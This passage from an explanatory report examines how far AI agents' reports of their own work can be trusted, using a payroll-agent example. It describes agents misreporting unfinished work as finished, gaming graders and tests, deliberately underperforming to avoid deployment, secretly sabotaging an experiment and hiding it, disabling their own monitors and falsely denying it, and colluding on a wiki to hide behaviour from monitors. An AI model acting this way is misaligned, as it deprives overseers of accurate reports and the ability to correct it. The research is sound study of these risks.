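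Five models played both roles. The table describes the senders in the games with 12 facts. The first three columns weight each fact by its importance to the sender, and the last gives the average payoff on a scale from −1 to 1.

| Sender | Left out | False claims, checkable | False claims, uncheckable | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.53 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.51 |
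| GPT-5 mini | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.51 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.52 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.47 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.52 | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.43 |

Lying about checkable facts seems to have brought little benefit, since GPT-5 mini earned as much as Grok with far fewer such lies. GPT-4.1 mini made no false claims and still earned more than Gemini. But it left out about half of the information, so a reader who assumed it had reported everything would have been misled.

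In the theory of verifiable disclosure, a wary receiver assumes the worst about anything missing. These receivers assumed only slightly below-average values for facts that senders left out. They had some reason to be lenient, because making a claim cost money and an honest sender might stay silent to save it. The payroll manager can remove that reason for silence by expecting complete reports and making them easy to produce.

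Models that persuaded well tended to judge other models' claims poorly. Kimi K2 Thinking was among the best senders but one of the weaker receivers, and Gemini 3 Flash was the reverse. Persuasive writing is therefore a poor reason for a manager to choose a model to review her agent's reports.

Mahmud and colleagues then varied the rules for one pair of models, with Grok as sender and GPT-5 mini as receiver. When they removed all checks and made claims free, false claims rose sharply and the receiver's estimates got worse. When the receiver could see the truth of every fact the sender disclosed, false claims largely disappeared, but Grok left out more and disclosed selectively.

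Pressure to win can therefore change what a model reveals, although the type of pressure seems to matter. Telling a model to maximise its payoff had almost no effect in the experiment by Hasani Balyani and colleagues, but removing the risk of exposure in MixTalk had a large effect, at least for Grok. The MixTalk senders also played roles in which people often exaggerate, such as selling a car, and faced a reader they might fool.

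Competition can have a similar effect on people. In *Competition, preference uncertainty, and jamming* (Minozzi and Woon, 2016), two human senders with private preferences advised one receiver. The senders consistently exaggerated, they did so more over time, and communication broke down. Two payroll agents competing for the same contract might likewise make increasingly exaggerated claims to the manager.

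### A separate reward for confessing

Besides a model's ordinary report, a developer can ask for a second one that doesn't affect the score for the work. OpenAI calls this second report a confession. As Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, a system message asks the model, after it has answered, to list the requirements a good answer should meet, say whether it met each one, and describe any doubts or judgement calls. Another language model, the judge, scores the confession only for honesty. A model that cheated can admit it and still keep the reward for its answer.

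The separate rewards are important because they change which report pays. Let v be the chance that the judge accepts a true admission, and f the chance that it accepts a false denial. Suppose that the payroll agent has already earned a reward of 1 for the fake program that prints the expected figures, and can earn another 1 for its confession. Its expected total is:

- for admitting the trick: 1 + v
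- for denying it: 1 + f

The agent earns more reward by admitting the trick than by denying it if v is greater than f. If v is 0.9 and f is 0.5, admitting earns 1.9 and denying earns 1.5. But if the agent loses the first reward whenever the judge learns of the trick, admitting earns 0.9 and denying earns 2 × 0.5 = 1, so the same agent does better by lying.

Barak and colleagues expect v to exceed f in most cases, because an admission directs the judge to the evidence. The payroll agent can point to the lines with the sample employees' figures. The judge would have to find those lines itself to reject a false denial.

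One experiment tested the idea with a deliberately weak judge, which scored both the answers and the confessions. The task was to write text in which each sentence had a specified number of words. The judge was bad at counting, and the model learned to exploit this by writing "(12)" after a sentence that was supposed to have 12 words, whatever its real length. During training, the judge became worse at spotting answers that broke the rules, while the confessions became more accurate, reaching almost 100%. In one confession, the model wrote that it had added the numbers without getting the counts right.

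This is encouraging because the judge didn't have to be able to catch the cheat unaided. But OpenAI didn't run a comparison in which the model was trained on the task but not on confessions, so we can't tell how much of the honesty came from the confession reward. Miscounting words is also an easy fault to prove.

In a later analysis, the team compared confessions before and after training on various tests that differed from the training tasks. When a model had misbehaved, the trained version was more likely to say it had failed a requirement and less likely to say it was unsure. When the model had behaved well, training made little difference to its confessions.

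In one test, by contrast, confessions became less complete after training. The model knew that a score above 50% would prevent its deployment, and it sometimes gave wrong answers on purpose. After training, more confessions admitted the wrong answers without saying that the aim was to stay below the threshold. Barak and colleagues regard most of these as borderline cases. Even so, the payroll manager might learn from such a confession what her agent did but not why, and the reason would be more useful for predicting its future work.

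It is also unclear whether the training made models more honest or just more thorough. The tests gave models reason to misbehave in their answers but little reason to lie in their confessions. OpenAI found no deliberate omissions in a sample of inaccurate confessions, even before the training. A stronger test would start with a model that lies in its confessions and check whether the training stops the lying.

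### What a confession can miss

A model can't confess to a failure it doesn't know about. Barak and colleagues report that confessions are more often inaccurate when a model failed through confusion than when it misbehaved on purpose. If the payroll agent has misunderstood the overtime rules, it will sincerely confirm that overtime is correct.

A confession's fixed format can also miss problems that nobody thought to ask about, which a model's free-form written reasoning may reveal. In OpenAI's early comparison, monitors that read confessions often did worse than monitors that read the reasoning. However, many of those tests were about whether a hint or bias had influenced the answer, whereas confessions are designed to report wrongdoing. Confessions may be more useful if future models reason less openly, since they also worked for models that wrote no reasoning.

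A more fundamental objection concerns the judge's errors. If these are random, they make training noisier but don't favour lying. For example, if the judge rejects one in ten true admissions and accepts one in ten false denials, admitting a fault earns an average reward of 0.9, while denying it earns 0.1.

Systematic errors are worse. Suppose the judge overlooks one kind of privacy flaw 99% of the time, and the flaw is hard to explain, so the judge rejects 5% of true admissions. Silence then earns an average reward of 0.99, and an admission earns 0.95. Training would favour silence about this flaw whenever it occurred, while still rewarding honesty about obvious tricks. This is the problem described earlier with the truthful and grader-pleasing reporters.

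As with the manager's spot checks, a developer could add a penalty for any omission the judge discovers. In this example, the penalty would have to exceed 4 to make admitting the flaw worthwhile, or 49 if the judge found the flaw only once in a thousand cases.

She could also plant flaws herself, so that she knows the right answer and can reward the model for admitting faults the judge would normally miss. This helps only if the honesty carries over to faults that nobody planted, and a model that recognises the planted cases might learn to be honest only about those. OpenAI's method avoids planted flaws. Its judge doesn't need to know the correct answers, so confession training can run on ordinary tasks throughout reinforcement learning.

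### An omission that ended with a direct question

MixTalk's senders left out more information when false claims became useless. An audit by researchers from Anthropic and other organisations found a similar omission in a simulated workplace. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes a scenario involving an AI agent at an AI company whose colleagues have overruled its objection to an experiment.

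In one transcript, Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly altered the experiment so that it would have no effect. It then posted a summary saying the run had completed successfully and without operational errors. The run had finished without errors, but the summary didn't mention the alteration. When the project lead asked whether any local changes were missing from the summary, the model disclosed what it had done. It later wrote that it had hidden its actions to avoid detection. That explanation is itself an unverified report, although the model's written reasoning before the alteration supports it.

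Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs and hid it in 11 of those. With so few runs, its true rate of hidden interference in this scenario could plausibly be anywhere from about a third to three quarters. Of the other 11 models, only Kimi K2.6 hid any interference, in one run of 20. Open interference was much more common. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 blocked or changed the experiment without permission in 13 runs but told the team each time.

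These rates are not a fair ranking of the models, because Lynch and colleagues were looking for failures and refined the scenario mainly against Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. Gemini 3.1 Pro also remarked in 12 of its 20 runs that it might be in a test. It hid its interference in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8. These proportions are similar, but 20 runs are too few to show whether the remark and the hiding are related.

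The agent in this transcript acted on its own view of the experiment, not to pass an evaluation, and wrote a summary that protected that choice. The practical lesson for the payroll manager is to ask specific questions, such as "Did you change anything that your summary leaves out?" This takes little effort and may expose an agent that omits facts but won't state a falsehood, though it won't expose one that is willing to lie outright.

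### True statements with another purpose

An agent that answers every question truthfully can still choose what else to say. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, study this freedom in AI debate, where two AI systems argue opposite sides to help a less capable judge reach the right verdict. Suppose one debater has to prove that a bridge is unsafe, and also aims to make the judge blame poor maintenance. It can choose accurate evidence of danger that also suggests repairs were neglected. The judge correctly concludes that the bridge is unsafe, but also forms an opinion about the cause, which nobody examined.

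They describe the debater's combined aim as Φ + λΨ. Φ measures success at the official task, Ψ measures success at the hidden aim, and λ is the weight the debater gives to the hidden aim. If several strategies do equally well on Φ, the debater can choose among them by Ψ without doing worse at the official task.

The paper then proves that this can happen in a formal model of debate. One debater reports the probability of each next step in a long computation. Its opponent can challenge any estimate that is too inaccurate, and the judge then checks it. The first debater adds a small amount, Δ, to each estimate if the hidden hypothesis is true and subtracts it if the hypothesis is false. As long as Δ is below 1/(16d), where d sets the precision of the checks, the first debater's chance of winning hardly changes. But over T steps, the amount the transcript reveals about the hypothesis grows at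 least in proportion to Δ²T, until it levels off.

The leak may be slow. The smallest value of d in the model is 150, which limits Δ to 1/2,400, so Δ²T reaches 1 only after about 5.8 million steps. The result proves mathematically that such a leak is possible, but it doesn't show that current models do this. In ordinary language, a debater could probably hint at a second conclusion much faster, since choosing one striking fact over another can change a reader's mind at once.

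As a partial remedy, Holland and colleagues let the opponent challenge a persistent lean as well as a single bad estimate. The opponent averages the signed errors over the last W steps, so honest errors tend to cancel out while a constant lean remains. This detects any constant lean of at least 1/(d√W). An honest debater with a true claim still wins at least 60% of the time, but a debater with a lean that large wins less than 1% of the time. To detect a lean of 1/(16d), the opponent has to look back over 256 steps, and the judge has to do more work to settle each challenge. The proof also covers only a lean in one direction. A debater could alternate between leaning up and leaning down in a fixed pattern, so that its errors cancel within the window but still reveal the hidden hypothesis to anyone who knows the pattern.

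## Deployed systems: what users, evaluators and developers have observed

In most of the experiments described so far, researchers chose the task and often planted a fault. People who use AI agents for their own work can see how agents report when nobody has planted one. But they rarely run the same job twice under different conditions, so they often can't tell why an agent behaved as it did.

### Unfinished work reported as finished

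In April 2026 Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, described his experience with Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 in Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*. He often had these models work alone on long, difficult tasks that no program could easily check. On large tasks with loose instructions, Opus 4.5 regularly left parts undone and then claimed to have finished. It tended to skip the harder parts. Its closing message often gave a long list of what it had done, sometimes with tick marks, and played down or left out the unfinished parts.

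Greenblatt once asked Opus 4.5 to convert some software to asynchronous code, which can start one operation before another has ended. The agent wrote asynchronous versions of most functions but left the program running on the old ones. The existing tests passed because the code they tested hadn't changed. In its summary, the agent called this an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for compatibility.

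The agents were much more candid when he questioned them directly. If he asked whether an agent had completed the full instructions, it typically said at once that it hadn't. One agent ran a script to set up new machines, saw error messages and reported only that the task was done, but acknowledged the failure when he asked. Another built a set of multi-step questions whose wording gave away an intermediate answer. It showed him a neatly formatted sample without comment, then named the flaw as soon as he asked if there were any issues.

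Greenblatt says he hasn't seen Anthropic's models lie directly in an obviously intentional way, but he describes something close to it. To stop agents from finishing early, he let them exit only after printing a sentence saying that they had thoroughly completed the task and a checklist. They sometimes printed it when it was false. An agent may treat such a sentence as a password rather than a claim, so a manager might learn little from requiring it.

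A pure evaluation optimiser would deny an omission whenever a denial scored better. These agents may admit omissions because they are fairly honest when asked. Alternatively, the graders in training may have read the final write-up and seldom asked follow-up questions, so training never rewarded denials. In that case, the agents might become less candid if developers began to train on such questions with a grader that false denials could fool.

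### Write-ups that persuade the reviewer

When Greenblatt told a separate copy of the model to be critical and to distrust existing descriptions, it often gave a reasonable account of simpler work. But when an agent launched its own reviewer, it sometimes wrote instructions that led to a milder review. Some write-ups also convinced reviewers that an agent had achieved something it hadn't, occasionally even when the reviewers had instructions to look for that exact kind of cheating.

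Reviewers' ratings could also be a poor guide to real progress, partly because runs that cheated accomplished less but looked better. This is a problem for anyone who runs several agents and keeps the result with the best rating. In one project, several agents tried to raise the same score, and Greenblatt asked another agent to merge their approaches, one of which was plainly cheating. The merging agent knew this and said so when he asked, but it hadn't drawn attention to the cheating in its summary, and he wasted time tuning the combination.

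Some of the cheating was close to legitimate work. An agent building a software exploit may have good reason to simulate one part while it works on another, but some agents then presented mostly simulated results as full successes. On certain very hard tasks without a clean automatic score, Greenblatt saw Opus 4.6 cheat well over half the time.

His countermeasures helped but needed his own judgement. He estimated that prompts and reviews tailored to the problem solved about 80% of one aspect and 50% of another. He also noticed that reviewers were somewhat worse at judging a project if the agents working on it had already used periodic reviews to steer their work. This is only his impression, but Goodhart's law would predict it. The payroll manager may learn less from a final review if the agent has already revised its program to satisfy earlier reviewers.

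### A general aim or a set of habits

Greenblatt calls this tendency to make work look successful "apparent-success-seeking". He suspects that much of it comes from a mixture of motives that scored well in training, combined with motivated reasoning, rather than from a plan to deceive. He mainly blames the way developers grade tasks that are hard to check.

He is less sure how much of the behaviour reflects a wrong aim and how much a lack of skill. The agents were reluctant to test their software end to end and preferred narrow tests they could expect to pass. They may have been avoiding bad news or may just have had poor judgement about testing. He also saw more cheating from Opus 4.6 than from Opus 4.5, but he had begun to set tasks that invite cheating at about the time he switched, so the change in tasks may explain some of the difference.

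He sees about a 70% chance that the problem will be greatly reduced within a year (by April 2027), and about a 45% chance that it will virtually disappear, on tasks as hard for future models as his were for these models. He also thinks similar behaviour will very likely persist on the tasks that are hardest to check, where experts disagree and no program can settle the answer.

Other people who use such models every day attribute the same behaviour to fixed habits left by training rather than to a flexible pursuit of reward. A habit persists even when it is pointless, whereas an agent that pursues reward flexibly adjusts to what will win approval this time. They consider overselling a habit, because an agent that wanted Greenblatt's approval would have stopped once it understood that he disliked it. They accept that models can pursue a score ruthlessly when a task looks like a test, but argue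 that this is a poor guide to ordinary work, where the same models are useful and, in their experience, hardly ever cheat.

Researchers who disagree with the habit explanation cite the contrastive belief updates described earlier, in which OpenAI and Apollo Research changed models' behaviour by changing their beliefs about a grader. A fixed habit wouldn't change to match a newly invented grader preference. Defenders of the habit explanation accept that result, so the remaining dispute is over how much everyday behaviour depends on beliefs about a grader.

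Some participants in the dispute think the main factor is whether an agent works through long unsupervised runs or short ones with frequent correction. That could explain why Greenblatt, who often works with long runs, sees more misconduct than most users. Others suspect that reinforcement learning also produces the helpful behaviour seen in ordinary use, because the graders are so complex that serving the user is the easiest way to score well.

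The two explanations predict different reports. If overselling is a habit, the payroll agent will inflate its reports in much the same way for every reader. The manager can learn to discount them, as a receiver can subtract a constant bias, and direct questions should keep working. If the agent instead adjusts to its reader, its reports will be most misleading about what she is least able to check, and if she blocks one evasion, it will find another.

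Greenblatt's account gives some support to each. The agents' truthful answers to direct questions fit a habit. But when he tried to stop agents from finishing early, they gave one excuse after another, citing time limits that didn't exist or listing a problem as future work instead of fixing it. They also responded more readily to a hint from a person than to criticism from an AI reviewer. A cleaner test would give copies of an agent the same unfinished job and vary only who will read the report and what that reader can check.

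### What a loophole does to a score

Evaluators can search the full logs of what an agent did, which most users never read. In December 2025 Hamin and Edelman described how the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), searched logs of past evaluations for cheating. A language model looked through the logs, and people confirmed each successful cheat.

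| Benchmark | Intended task | How agents cheated | Share of attempts that succeeded by cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Find a secret string by hacking | Looked up the answer online | At least 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fix a real bug | Looked up later versions of the code | At least 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fix a real bug | Switched off checks or wrote code to suit the tests | At least 0.2% |
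| CVE-Bench (CAISI's version) | Exploit a known flaw in a server | Overwhelmed the server instead | At least 4.8% |

These averages hide differences between models. The 0.2% for code written to suit the tests came entirely from OpenAI's o4-mini, which passed five of 498 tasks this way, while four other models passed none. In one of those tasks, a check in the software failed under certain conditions, and o4-mini was supposed to fix the cause but disabled the check instead.

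CAISI found that unsuccessful attempts were much more common. All 14 models in one analysis sometimes tried to guess the secret string, and none succeeded. Several models edited the test files for coding tasks, but the grader restored the files before scoring, so the edits did not affect their scores. The low rates in the table therefore depend partly on how well the evaluators had closed the loopholes.

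CAISI counts an action as cheating if it defeats what the evaluator meant to measure, whether or not the model knew that. NIST explains that only the evaluator's intention matters for the validity of a score. Loopholes can also distort comparisons between agents. Suppose one payroll agent passes 60 of 100 tasks by doing the work, while another passes 57 that way and five more through a loophole. The second scores 62, so a manager who compares only the scores will choose the less capable agent. NIST warns that loopholes can penalise models that keep to the intent of their instructions. It also cites a case where the evaluation company Scale AI caught models looking up benchmark answers. Blocking a site that hosted many of the benchmarks lowered performance by about 15%.

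Newer models still cheat. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, a study of simulated hacking tasks with explicit limits. Every model sometimes tried to cheat. The rate for GPT-5.4 was 14.1%, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. More capable models didn't consistently cheat more often, which suggests that the details of training matter. In one evaluation that AISI had accidentally made impossible, a model ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's systems.

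AISI also asked the models whether they had done anything suspicious or prohibited. The models didn't reliably admit their attempts to cheat, and they described those attempts as wrong less than half the time. They often described what they had done as allowed, perhaps sincerely. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating either.

This seems to conflict with Greenblatt's experience, but the questions differed. Whether an agent finished its instructions is mostly a question of fact, while deciding whether it cheated also requires a judgement about the rules. A model that misunderstood the rules could answer sincerely and still be wrong. The payroll manager might therefore do better to ask "Does the code contain any of the sample employees' figures?" than "Did you cheat?" The models and tasks also differed, so the comparison doesn't establish that the wording caused the different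 results.

AISI checks transcripts by hand before it publishes results on what a model can do. To the best of its knowledge, no cheat has inflated those results, though it would not know about a cheat that its reviewers missed. The checking also takes time, and cheating can make a result unusable. AISI notes that cheating significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

### How often it happens in ordinary use

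METR's catalogue *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. In 25 of them, the agent both exceeded its task and took steps to conceal something or avoid detection. The catalogue is a poor basis for estimating how often agents misbehave or how often they hide it, because people tend to publish striking cases and it doesn't count the sessions in which nothing went wrong.

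Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found severe misrepresentation of success in about 2% of them, and severe evasion of monitoring in about 2%. Some agents falsely claimed that a reviewing agent had approved their work. Others reasoned that they shouldn't disable tests and then quietly disabled them. Transluce used natural sessions partly to avoid models recognising that they were being tested.

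If the 2% rate applied to the payroll manager and each session were independent, she would have a 64% chance of meeting at least one severe misrepresentation in 50 sessions. But to interpret a report of success, she needs to know how often failed work is reported as successful. If 10% of sessions failed and all the severe misrepresentation occurred in those, one failure in five would come with a severely misleading account. Milder overselling would increase the proportion of failures with misleading accounts.

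### When the developer is the sender

A developer knows more about its model's behaviour than almost anyone else, but it also wants people to use the model. Its favourable reports about the model are therefore open to some of the same doubts as the payroll agent's claim of "complete and correct".

Developers present much of their evidence in system cards, which describe how they tested a new model. Greenblatt found that Opus 4.5 and 4.6 behaved much worse than he would have expected from their system cards. He suggests this was partly because he used the models in unusual ways, and partly because Anthropic had fitted them too closely to its own measures and internal experience. Commercial incentives or other biases might explain the rest.

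Anthropic's system card for a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, describes it as the company's best-aligned release "on essentially every dimension we can measure". Greenblatt, who had only public documents to work from, speculated that it was only somewhat better on the problems he had seen. On impossible tasks with clear instructions not to cheat, it still cheated about 20% of the time, much like earlier models. He also sees a general problem with comparing models on a fixed set of tasks. In his experience, agents misbehave most near the limit of their ability, and a more capable model may be further from its limit on the old tasks. Its better results could then come from the tasks being easier for it as well as from better alignment.

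Bad news from a developer is usually more credible than good news. In September 2026 OpenAI abandoned the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch by October. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had become worse than its predecessor in two areas: it wasn't always honest with users about what it had or hadn't done, and it pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission. The decision was not cheap talk, because OpenAI gave up a product by making it.

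GPT-6.1 Astra was also better than earlier models at completing difficult tasks without help, so greater capability did not bring more honest reports. OpenAI rejected it, thereby applying the second round of selection that Mallen and Shlegeris describe. If developers keep choosing models by the same honesty tests, they may also favour models that have only learned to recognise those tests.

OpenAI disclosed two further incidents in October, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) gives the details. On October 3, an agent running GPT-6.1 Sol switched off security alerts while it fixed a testing system. It had instructions not to send messages on the workplace chat app, and may have applied them too broadly. Three days later, an agent running GPT-6 Astra removed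 its monitor while copying code from another project, then told the programmer it hadn't.

OpenAI had no satisfying explanation for either case and could not say whether the agents had followed instructions too zealously or tended to evade monitoring. The second agent may have lied in its false denial, or it may not have noticed that its copy lacked the monitor. To tell which, investigators would need evidence of whether the agent represented the monitor as missing when it answered. They could show that the denial was false by inspecting the code, but no similar inspection would reveal the agent's aim.

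A developer's disclosures can also be incomplete. Fortune (2026) reports that outside researchers, the Nightingale collective, revealed that OpenAI's agents had used a largely dormant German programming wiki as a private message board for about two months. The researchers attributed more than 15,000 edits to AI agents, which shared tips for cheating, hacking and hiding their behaviour from human monitors. When moderators began to delete the pages, one agent posted a workaround for the others.

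OpenAI had chosen not to disclose the incident. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* quotes its explanation that the case was "similar to the ones we'd shared". This may have been a sincere judgement about what was new, but outsiders could not assess it without knowing that the incident had happened. The number of published incidents is therefore a minimum, and it depends partly on the developer's willingness to publish.

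OpenAI also said that it needed to define standards for when and how it shares such incidents. Readers can treat a missing record as bad news only if they know which records should exist. A developer could commit in advance to publishing every confirmed case of an agent misreporting its own actions. If it then published nothing, it would be implying that it had found no such cases, and outsiders could sometimes prove that false, as the Nightingale collective's discovery suggests.
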